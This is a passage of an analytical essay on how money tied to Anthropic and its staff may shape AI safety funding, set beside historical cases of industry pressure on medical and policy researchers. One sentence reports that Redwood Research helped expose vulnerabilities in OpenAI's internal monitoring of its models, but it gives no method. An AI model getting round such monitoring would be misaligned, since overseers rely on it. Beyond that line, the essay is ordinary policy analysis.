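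In September 2026, Bass (2026) gave a much more exact figure on X, claiming that the stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass also claimed that the stock sits in Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's private foundation, and makes up most of its portfolio, and concluded that METR and other safety groups could not afford to let Anthropic fail. The couple have not confirmed where the stock is held or how much it is worth. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists total assets of $7.94 billion for 2024, but the couple moved the stake after that year ended. The foundation's 2025 return should show whether the stake went there.

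If Bass is right, the foundation would hold about $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock. Its other assets would be worth roughly $7.9 billion if they had not changed much, so Anthropic would account for about half of the total. The foundation's expenses in 2024 were $377 million. At that rate, the other half would last about 21 years without earning anything, so the grants would survive Anthropic's collapse. Bass has a better point about growth, because a rising share price would let the foundation give away much more. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff and that the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient would probably help decide where the extra money went.

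Charities that hold Anthropic shares have little power over the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements, published with Anthropic's stock-market filing, that irrevocably give the votes of charitable shareholders to Dario Amodei. These charities gain when Anthropic does well but can't use their votes to make it more careful.

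### Karnofsky and the conflict-of-interest policy

After 2021, Karnofsky helped lead the largest funder of AI safety work while married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and that he often opened meetings by mentioning the marriage if he wasn't sure people knew. Amodei held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky said she had no immediate plan to give up the rest, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. He added that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran even if she owned none of it.

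Karnofsky's main defense was that his views ran against his family's financial interest. He said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. A pause probably would lower their value, but the claim is harder to accept for safety standards that companies enforce on themselves, which he was exploring in 2023. As one questioner pointed out to him, companies can use such standards to keep governments from regulating them.

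Karnofsky said then that he might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or leave the area altogether. When he later moved to policy work, he said the new job would give him no authority over grants. Outsiders can't check which grants he had stepped back from before that, because Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing such information by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, on the grounds that some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic. A year later he led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

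Open Philanthropy handles conflicts of interest internally. According to the public summary of its policy, employees who investigate grants must list any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and decides which conflicts need action. Depending on how strong the tie is and whether anyone else could do the review, the team may bring in an independent reviewer, take the employee off the case, or only require the employee to tell the other people who approve the grant. No employee may trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

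Open Philanthropy's conflict of interest policy does not automatically require anyone to step aside. One of its examples of a lasting conflict is an employee whose spouse is an executive at an organization that receives grants, and even then the response is a matter of judgment. The policy doesn't require Open Philanthropy to disclose conflicts publicly, whereas medical journals ask authors to publish theirs. It covers employees and doesn't mention donors' investments. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has a *Conflict of Interest Policy* that opens with the same wording apart from the name.

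A stricter rule of automatic recusal might leave grant decisions to people who know nothing about the subject. In a field this small, the people who understand a research group well enough to judge it have often worked or lived with its members. Still, the funder is asking outsiders to trust its lawyers' judgment about which relationships require recusal. The published policy isn't enough to confirm or rule out favoritism toward Anthropic.

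### The money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Lab employees may soon rival Coefficient Giving as a source of AI safety funding. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which have grown in value along with the company.

| Estimate | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, March 2026 | Company valuation of $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
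| Sataua, October 2026 | Latest private share price | $79.4 billion |
| Pollard, November 2026 | Price at the stock-market flotation | $112 billion |

The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months without the founders promising anything more, so any charity hoping for a share has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. But the money is far from certain. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom.

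The founders can also give away nearly all their shares and still control most votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that carries 50.1% of those votes and belongs to a company the seven founders control. A founder can stay in that company by keeping only 2% of the ordinary Class A shares they held at the IPO. A separate trust elects most of the board. Recipients of the founders' donations may therefore be taking money from people who still run the lab.

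Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, the first such sale. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Sataua valued this stake at about $50 billion and reported that the fund might support nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers affected by AI.

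Much of the giving will probably have nothing to do with the labs, as Pollard's reporting suggests. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, and donors in that movement often give through GiveWell, which recommends charities that hand out malaria nets and vaccines. Some of the money will go to politics. Transformer counted $401,250 in gifts from employees to the campaigns of four politicians who favor AI safety regulation, and the company itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs such candidates.

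Transformer expects most of the money for AI safety to go to model testing, alignment research and practical governance proposals, and little to go to PauseAI, MIRI or Evitable, which take a harder line against the labs. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might serve as the company's outside reviewers, although the revised policy requires that reviewers have no financial interest in the company.

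### Threats, self-censorship and selection

Funding could reduce criticism of a lab if a funder threatened to withdraw a grant, if grantees held back without being asked, or if funders mostly chose groups that were unlikely to criticize. Each possibility requires different evidence, though people tend to conflate them.

There seems to be no public case of Coefficient Giving or a donor at a lab threatening a grantee over criticism. The closest is an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, that Coefficient does not fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But refusing to fund a group isn't a threat, and Elmore can only infer the motive. A grantee who had given in to a threat would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. However, Moskovitz has now told Anthropic in a national newspaper to slow down, and it would be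 strange for a grantee to lose his funding for agreeing with him.

Self-censorship is even harder to detect because the funder does nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has reported that some groups were afraid to sign a statement criticizing Anthropic. Other evidence is mostly about what people fear might happen. METR says it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality", so it evidently thinks a donor could affect its judgment or seem to. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that groups taking money from lab employees would lose credibility because the public would see them as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders, which gives groups a selfish reason to avoid such donors.

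Money seems most likely to mute criticism through selection, which doesn't require anyone to behave badly or misstate their views. Donors support groups they agree with, those groups hire more people and publish more, and groups the donors dislike stay small. A forum post applied this to Anthropic's staff, arguing that they share friends, information, financial advisers and a stake in the company, so their donations would lean the same way even if they never discussed them. The post conceded that employees of drug companies give to critics of drug companies, and that some Anthropic staff might well fund groups close to PauseAI. But even a tendency to lean the same way could reshape a small field when the donors have this much money.

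Coefficient Giving has admitted to part of the problem. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, it said that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots". When funding is this concentrated, the main funder's preferences have more influence, whatever the reasons for them.

It is much harder to show that the preference exists to protect Anthropic. A funder might reject PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work, and plenty of people without Anthropic shares agree. Some of McLean's interviewees considered campaigning for a pause a mistake. A fair test would compare equally good applicants who criticize different companies equally harshly. If critics of OpenAI won grants and critics of Anthropic didn't, a dislike of protest couldn't explain the gap. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would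 require the funder's records of rejected applications.

Some funded groups criticize the labs anyway. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, took part in the exercise that exposed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Transformer, which covers AI policy, names Coefficient as its main funder and still printed Elmore's accusation. It also said donations from Anthropic staff might favor groups that make the company look responsible. But Redwood worked with OpenAI's cooperation and found problems that OpenAI could fix, and Transformer was reporting on a dispute. Neither told a lab to stop building advanced AI, so both examples fit the idea that funders prefer moderate critics.

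### Whether the fear itself is a corporate product

Bass's main complaint, almost the reverse of the one about silence, is that money from Anthropic's growth pays for both alarming articles about AI and the evaluators who are supposed to deal with the danger, so that Anthropic profits from a fear its own backers spread. Other skeptics say the labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get regulations that shut out smaller competitors.

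In October, Alexander (2026) replied to such theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The essay's best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, who began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after quitting Google. Their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which counts against the idea that the fear comes from corporate interest.

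The timing is also evidence against a plot. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence with MIRI's circle in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI companies. He founded Anthropic four years later, so he is very unlikely to have been promoting it at the time.

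A few of Alexander's examples are less independent than they appear. Alexander cites Paul Christiano as someone who left OpenAI and kept warning about AI, but Christiano was also one of the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky. The survey doesn't depend on people like him and is enough to refute the claim that lab money created the fear of AI.

The survey Alexander cites doesn't settle whether the money makes people reluctant to criticize a particular lab. It measured how dangerous researchers think AI is, and someone who thinks it is very dangerous may still decide not to name Anthropic. A nonprofit could sincerely warn about extinction all year without criticizing the company whose employees it hopes will donate. The survey therefore gives Alexander a good answer to Bass and to people who think safety is a marketing trick, but it doesn't address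 Elmore's accusation, which is about which critics get paid.

### Measuring one organization's dependence

Examining financial dependence one group at a time is more useful, because arguments about the whole field soon become vague. How much trouble a group would be in if it lost its biggest funder depends on the funder's share of the budget, the group's savings, and who else might fund it.

If a group normally spends what it takes in, the first two can be combined:

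months of survival = reserves ÷ (monthly spending × the funder's share of income)

Suppose a group spends $500,000 a month, gets 75% of its income from one funder, and has $3 million saved. Losing the funder would leave it short by $375,000 a month, so its savings would last eight months. If the funder supplied only 20%, the shortfall would be $100,000 a month and the same savings would last 30 months. If finding a new donor took a year, the group would have to lay people off in the first case but not in the second. Even without new donors, the group could make itself safer by saving more. At 75% dependence, savings of $9 million would last 24 months.

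GiveWell, which developed alongside Open Philanthropy, has a limit of this kind. GiveWell (2017) says that it caps operating support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses. The cap covers only operating costs. Coefficient has separately committed $1 billion to GiveWell, presumably to pass on to charities, so an outsider should ask about both kinds of funding.

In explaining its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any group's funding. It was comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, and it admitted that this was less true of other groups it funded in the same field. Open Philanthropy therefore had less leverage over OpenAI than over the small groups that might criticize an AI lab.

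Other possible funders need to be counted carefully, because their money may also be tied to the labs. Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as organizations that advise large donors on AI safety. Another possible funder is the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation and Coefficient share several interests, including AI resilience, and the foundation has hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen. But a group that criticizes OpenAI could hardly rely on the OpenAI Foundation for funding. Coefficient invites donors with more than $250,000 a year to give through its funds, so money from Anthropic employees could reach a group under Coefficient's name. If two funders each supply 40% of a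 budget and both depend on Anthropic's share price, a crash in that price would put 80% of the budget at risk.

Safety groups differ in which funding they will accept. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, takes money from large labs. When Transformer checked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from lab employees.

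METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that its practice was much stricter than this rule. Read literally, the rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer or a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" contradicts what METR says about its funding, and the supposed $7.7 billion in a foundation's account is no evidence for it. Bass would need to show what share of METR's income comes from funders who hold Anthropic stock, and how many months METR could keep working without them.

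## Protecting independence: lessons from scientists funded by the industries they criticize

Nobody has measured how much donors with lab ties affect what AI safety groups publish. Medical researchers have studied a similar question since the 1990s, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and most trial reports name their funders. Several scientists have also had public disputes with their sponsors, which left detailed records of what did and didn't protect them.

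### How much industry money changes results

The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review in which Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Their estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to be useful.

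Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of bias, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so some of the gap probably arises when people write up the findings. The pattern also appears in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* covers industry-sponsored trials from 2019 to 2022. In its figures, results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders.

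These correlations have several possible causes. A company may get favorable results honestly because it is good at predicting which drugs work. It may also get them by testing its drug against a weak competitor or hiring scientists who already like the product. The ratio of 1.27 combines all these causes, so readers can't use it to determine whether a particular study is biased. They also can't apply it to AI safety, because criticism of a lab has no standard outcome to count.

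Comparisons of published studies also miss studies that were never published. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, cites a survey of 2,100 university life scientists. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those scientists, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said they had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome findings. The survey did not establish whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay. Rennie also cites a study of joint university-industry research centers, in which 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information before publication.

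### Betty Dong and Boots

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three rivals. Dong had published a letter favorable to Synthroid the year before, and both sides expected the study to favor it too. The contract she signed in 1988 made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent". The university forbade such clauses, but the contract somehow missed the review that should have caught this one.

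By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four drugs were equivalent. She and her colleagues calculated that replacing Synthroid with the other three might save $356 million a year. Boots, which had taken over the manufacturer, spent the next four years attacking the study and complained to UCSF's chancellor and several department heads. The university investigated twice, found only minor problems, and told Boots there was no reason to suppress the paper.

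JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. A new university lawyer then read the contract and advised the researchers to withdraw the paper, because UCSF would not defend them if Boots sued. Dong withdrew it 12 days before its publication date. Boots employees then published her data with the opposite conclusion and without crediting her team, in a journal where one of the employees was an associate editor.

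Boots's new owner, Knoll, stopped opposing publication in November 1996, after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation and pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the paper came out the following April. The delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). The Nation reports that a large class-action lawsuit followed. The company's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have endangered millions of patients, and the company denied threatening to sue.

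UCSF had the right policy and had cleared Dong of wrongdoing, yet it backed down when it thought a lawsuit might be expensive. Rennie argued that the university could have asked a judge to rule on the clause, and doubted that Boots would have sued, given the bad publicity a suit would bring.

The American Thyroid Association got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Its members debated whether to ask Knoll to allow publication, and narrowly voted against it. At the same meeting, they agreed to write to drug companies opposing such clauses in general. Evidently they found it easier to object to a practice than to criticize their main sponsor by name. Readers of AI safety groups' statements might watch for this too, since a statement about "frontier developers" can be a way to avoid naming one.

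### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had a longer and nastier dispute with the drug company Apotex, which sponsored two trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. According to *The Olivieri Report* (2001), the product of an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, the 1993 contract for one trial let Apotex control the release of data for a year after the trial ended. The 1995 contract for the other had no confidentiality clause. Apotex could end either trial at any time.

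In early 1996 Olivieri saw signs in the second trial that the drug was losing its effect. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, but the head of the hospital's ethics board directed her to inform patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials on the same day and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else. It made these threats even though the finding came from the trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause.

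Olivieri presented her results at a scientific meeting anyway. In February 1997 she identified a second, potentially more serious risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. She told patients and regulators despite further warnings. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defense organization for doctors, paid for her lawyers for the first two years. The hospital and the University of Toronto gave her no effective support until 1999.

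During the dispute, the university was negotiating with Apotex over what would have been the largest donation in its history. In 1999 the university's president wrote to Canada's prime minister opposing changes to drug patent rules that would have cost Apotex money, and he later apologized to the university. CAUT's inquiry warned that gifts can affect an institution in "pervasive and subtle" ways because people want to oblige donors. That seems to explain the university's inaction better than a secret bargain, for which the inquiry's overview offers no evidence.

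The hospital removed Olivieri as director of her program in January 1999, then restored her authority 19 days later after foreign scientists, CAUT and the university intervened. A review commissioned by the hospital had faulted her for not reporting the second risk to the hospital's ethics board, but CAUT's inquiry cleared her. Ontario's medical regulator consulted an independent panel of experts and also decided that no action against her was warranted. Its decision matters because CAUT, an association of university teachers, might be expected to side with a professor. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) describes the regulator's decision and adds that the university's dean of medicine then dismissed the matching complaints.

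In 2004 Olivieri and Apotex settled defamation claims against each other. Apotex agreed to pay her $800,000, and she agreed not to disparage the company or the drug, according to CAUT's *Apotex vs Olivieri*. Apotex then accused her of breaking her promise, which she denied. In November 2008, twelve years after her first warning, a judge ordered the company to honor the settlement, and it appealed, according to CAUT's *Apotex Inc a Corporation Above the Courts*.

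### Google and the New America Foundation

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a program at the New America Foundation in Washington that criticized the power of large technology companies. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, had donated $21 million to New America. No known contract limited what Lynn could publish. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said the foundation had never required staff to warn donors about work they might dislike.

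An informal expectation still existed. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that Slaughter became alarmed in 2016 about an Open Markets conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak. "Just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others," Slaughter wrote to Lynn, explaining that New America hoped to expand its relationship with Google.

In June 2017 Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. According to Lynn, Schmidt complained to Slaughter. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She insisted in an email that she was "absolutely not" acting on any response from Google, and that the problem was Lynn's failure to keep colleagues informed. Farrell notes in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied a connection.

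New America's board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people and reported that they did not generally see funder pressure as the reason for Lynn's departure. Their opinion carries some weight, though few of them can have known what Slaughter was thinking. She may well have sincerely wanted more notice. But the 2016 email shows that notice mattered so much because other programs needed Google's money, and a donor doesn't have to threaten a critic whose colleagues are already worried about their own budgets.

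Lynn and his team formed the independent Open Markets Institute. New America started publishing how much each donor gives and for what purpose, and told donors more clearly that it would keep its editorial independence. But it adopted no policy on whether staff owe donors a warning, so its researchers had to guess whether they did.

### The National Football League and the National Institutes of Health

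In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) promised $30 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, under a five-year agreement. Three years later NIH awarded a $16 million study of football-related brain injuries to Robert Stern, a Boston researcher who had criticized the league. The NFL said Stern was biased and backed out of funding the study.

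Democratic staff of a House committee concluded in 2016 that the NFL had pressed NIH to cancel the grant. The Los Angeles Times' *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study on football* (2016) reports that NIH had found no evidence that Stern was biased. The staff did see a conflict of interest in an NFL medical adviser who had applied for the same grant, lost, and then become a leading critic of the award. The league said it "categorically" rejected any suggestion of improper influence.

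NIH paid for Stern's study out of its own budget. It let its agreement with the NFL expire in August 2017 with $16 million unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017). NIH said it would welcome a simple donation that left it "broad latitude" in choosing research. The NFL later committed the remaining money to other government-funded brain research, including work at one of NIH's institutes.

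Of the four funders, the NFL had the least success in stopping the work, mainly because NIH could easily replace the money. A small nonprofit in NIH's position would probably have had to cancel the study or find a less controversial scientist. The league's leverage was also limited to money it hadn't yet paid.

All four disputes became famous because they went badly. Sponsors who quietly accept unwelcome results don't attract inquiries or newspaper investigations, so these cases are weak evidence of how often funders interfere. They are more useful for working out which protections would have helped.

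### An institute designed to resist its funders

The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, deals with a conflict much like the one between labs and their critics. Vehicle makers had reason to doubt research showing that exhaust fumes were harmful, and they did not trust the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated them, to study the question fairly. Environmentalists trusted the companies even less. The institute takes its core funding from the EPA and the vehicle makers in roughly equal shares.

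Neither funder controls the research. An independent board governs the institute, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside each report. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit the funders, and doesn't recommend regulations, so neither funder has much reason to treat it as the other's advocate.

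Its best-known test was the reanalysis of the Six Cities study, which followed more than 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the Harvard researchers who ran the study reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA relied on this work to propose tighter limits on fine particles, industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, and critics suspected it of hiding mistakes.

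Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa, which received the confidential data. The team first compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the Harvard calculations. Finally, it tried other statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income or climate between cities. It did the same for a larger study by the American Cancer Society.

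The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings. The team also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among less educated people, which the Harvard researchers had not emphasized. Industry had helped fund the institute that settled the scientific argument against it. The political dispute continued, and opponents of the EPA's rules kept asking for the raw data for years, but they could no longer plausibly claim that nobody outside Harvard had checked the findings.

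This model would suit some disagreements between AI labs and their critics very well. In the dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, a third party that METR and Anthropic had agreed on in advance could have examined the confidential evidence and published an opinion. The model would work less well for the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence, which can't be answered with data.

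### The comparison with tobacco

Pooling an industry's money doesn't guarantee independence. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies jointly funded a research council that presented itself as independent but helped them sustain doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. It had no funder with opposing interests, and the companies' lawyers had a say in some of the research it funded.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that funding universities has similar effects for technology companies, making them look responsible, giving them influence over academic events and research questions, and helping them find sympathetic academics. The Abdallas found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies.

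That count shows only how common the ties are. A professor who once held a small company fellowship is in a different position from one whose whole laboratory depends on a company, and the Abdallas did not test whether funded professors reached friendlier conclusions. The tobacco comparison also fits frontier labs poorly in one important way. Tobacco companies paid scientists to deny a danger, while the heads of several labs publicly say their products could cause human extinction. A lab can therefore fund research with frightening findings without embarrassment, but it has more reason to dislike research showing that its own safety measures don't work or that it should stop.

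The Abdallas' argument about research questions still applies, since a company that chooses whom to fund also shapes what a field studies. Medical reviews like the one by Lundh and colleagues would mostly miss this influence, because they compare the findings of existing studies and don't examine which questions went unstudied.

### Safeguards that AI safety groups could use

A guaranteed right to publish is the most obvious protection. Rennie advised scientists never to sign an agreement that gives a sponsor a veto. The University of California allowed sponsors at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if they wanted to file a patent. An outside evaluator could ask a lab for similar terms, with a fixed deadline after which the evaluator may publish even if the lab objects. METR's early 2026 pilot already ruled out a veto, so redaction remains the weak point. To address this, someone unconnected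 to either side could read the full text and judge whether the redactions were justified.

A good contract is of limited use to a group that can't afford to defend it. UCSF dropped its promise to its researchers when money was at stake, and Olivieri could hold out partly because an organization created to defend doctors was paying her lawyers. A small evaluator should find out who would pay for its defense before it signs anything. Several evaluators could also share a legal fund, which would cost each of them less than insuring alone.

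Pooled money makes it harder for one donor to punish a critic, if the donors don't choose the grantees. AI safety funders have tried versions of this. In 2023 several labs and philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, combines public money with contributions from charities and companies, including Anthropic. The Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute because a government runs it. But both funds mostly support technical research, and neither is responsible for settling disputes between a lab and its critics.

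Fixed multi-year grants would have reduced the NFL's leverage, particularly if the league had paid in advance. Such grants are familiar in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a three-year grant, although this provided security to a lab rather than a critic. A grant protects a critic less as it nears its end, when the critic has to think about renewal. Grants from different donors that expire in different years would reduce this problem.

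Limiting any one funder's share addresses the same danger. Rennie suggested that academic societies consider capping each sponsor at 5% of the total, but that would require at least 20 sponsors, which is unrealistic for most AI safety groups. GiveWell's 20% cap on operating support from each of its largest funders would require only five, but many groups would struggle to find even five without turning to people who own stock in the labs.

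Disclosure is easier, and it has been valuable in medicine. Gideon Koren, Olivieri's former collaborator, published favorable findings on deferiprone without revealing that Apotex funded his research, so readers had no reason to discount them. Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect of sponsorship only because most trials name their funders. If AI safety groups listed their funders, their staff's shares in AI labs and their access agreements in a standard form in every report, someone could eventually study them in a similar way.

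Recusal works best when there are enough qualified people to replace whoever steps aside. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts without financial ties to the company to review Dong's paper, and AI safety is a smaller field than thyroid medicine. Coefficient Giving decides case by case whether an employee should be recused. A stricter approach for grants to critics of a particular lab would bring in reviewers from outside AI, such as auditors or drug safety specialists, and have a technical expert with declared ties advise them without a vote.

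### Where the comparison breaks down

Boots and Apotex each paid for the research, owned the product under test and stood to lose sales if the results were bad. In AI safety these roles are usually separate, because donors with ties to labs supply most of the money and the labs supply access. An evaluator that refuses all lab money still depends on a lab for the model it wants to test. Apotex also controlled access to its product, and it twice stopped supplying deferiprone to Olivieri's patients, once by ending the trials and again that autumn.

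The safeguards therefore belong in different agreements. A right to publish matters most in the contract that gives an evaluator access, because a lab could use that contract to block a finding. Adding the right to a grant from Coefficient would do little harm, but there is no known case of Coefficient vetoing a grantee's report. Long grants and caps on funding belong in agreements with donors, because a group may worry about its next budget.

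These protections do little for people whom donors never fund. Dong and Olivieri already had university posts, and Lynn already had a program with eight full-time employees. A protest group that wants labs to shut down has no grant that a multi-year term could protect. Donors with lab shares who want to support real scrutiny could give money irrevocably to a fund whose trustees hold no such shares, and let the trustees choose which critics to support. The donors would have to accept that the trustees might fund people campaigning to close the company that made the donors rich.

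## Weighing the personal cost of criticizing a lab

Secure funding protects an organization better than it protects the people who work there. A researcher who criticizes a lab may lose a future job, company shares or the good opinion of friends, while everyone benefits if the lab becomes safer. For this reason, a 2024 LessWrong post called criticism of the labs "an under-incentivized public good". In economics, a public good is something people can enjoy without paying for it, so they tend to supply too little of it.

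### The 2024 argument about jobs, money and status

The post's most important claim is that many people who enter AI safety hope to work at a lab and expect that a reputation for criticizing labs would rule this out. The author agreed with them. If they are right, harsh criticism will come mainly from people who have already given up on working at a lab, and we can't infer much from everyone else's silence about what they think.

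The author also thought that the labs and Open Philanthropy controlled so much of the field's money that people became noticeably more careful about both when funding got scarcer. Groups that criticized the labs or took their case to the public also lost status in effective altruist circles, where they got a reputation for being "unilateralist", "not serious" or "untrustworthy". The author conceded that people often had real doubts about these groups, but suspected that the doubts spread further when a group was openly critical of labs.

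The subtlest claim is that young researchers may fear that disagreeing with the labs' strategy will look like poor judgment. Employers and funders in the field prize good judgment, and it is sensible to look for it, but nobody can measure it. An employer could sincerely reject a critic for poor judgment, and the critic would never learn whether the criticism was the reason. The author found it easier to think critically about the labs after spending time in London and Washington, where fewer people have ties to them, but admitted that someone moving in the other direction might have had the opposite experience.

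Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website, AI Lab Watch, graded the labs on safety, agreed with only part of this. He accepted that people often avoid criticizing labs publicly because they fear consequences for themselves, their organization or their associates. But he was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. He said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his website, though people who disliked it might not have told him. He also thought most of the complaints about Conjecture, one of the groups with a bad reputation, were legitimate. He preferred the word "evaluation" to "criticism" because an evaluator should also notice what labs do well.

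The author replied that AI Lab Watch didn't really threaten the labs' interests, and that people in effective altruism welcome a detailed scorecard more than an attack on the whole idea of responsible scaling policies. Both may have described their own experience correctly. Someone who grades labs on how well they carry out their safety plans will probably suffer less for it than someone who calls the plans worthless. But neither named anyone a lab had refused to hire, so the exchange is much better evidence that people fear punishment than that labs punish critics.

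### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some former OpenAI employees had a more concrete reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticize it for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was likely worth millions of dollars.

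OpenAI's employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary, and they tended to assume that nobody could take back vested equity. But a separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, according to a follow-up Vox report that the blogger Hasnain quotes. Under the agreement that OpenAI then asked them to sign, they had no claim to any equity it didn't cover, and they could keep the rest only if the agreement stayed in effect.

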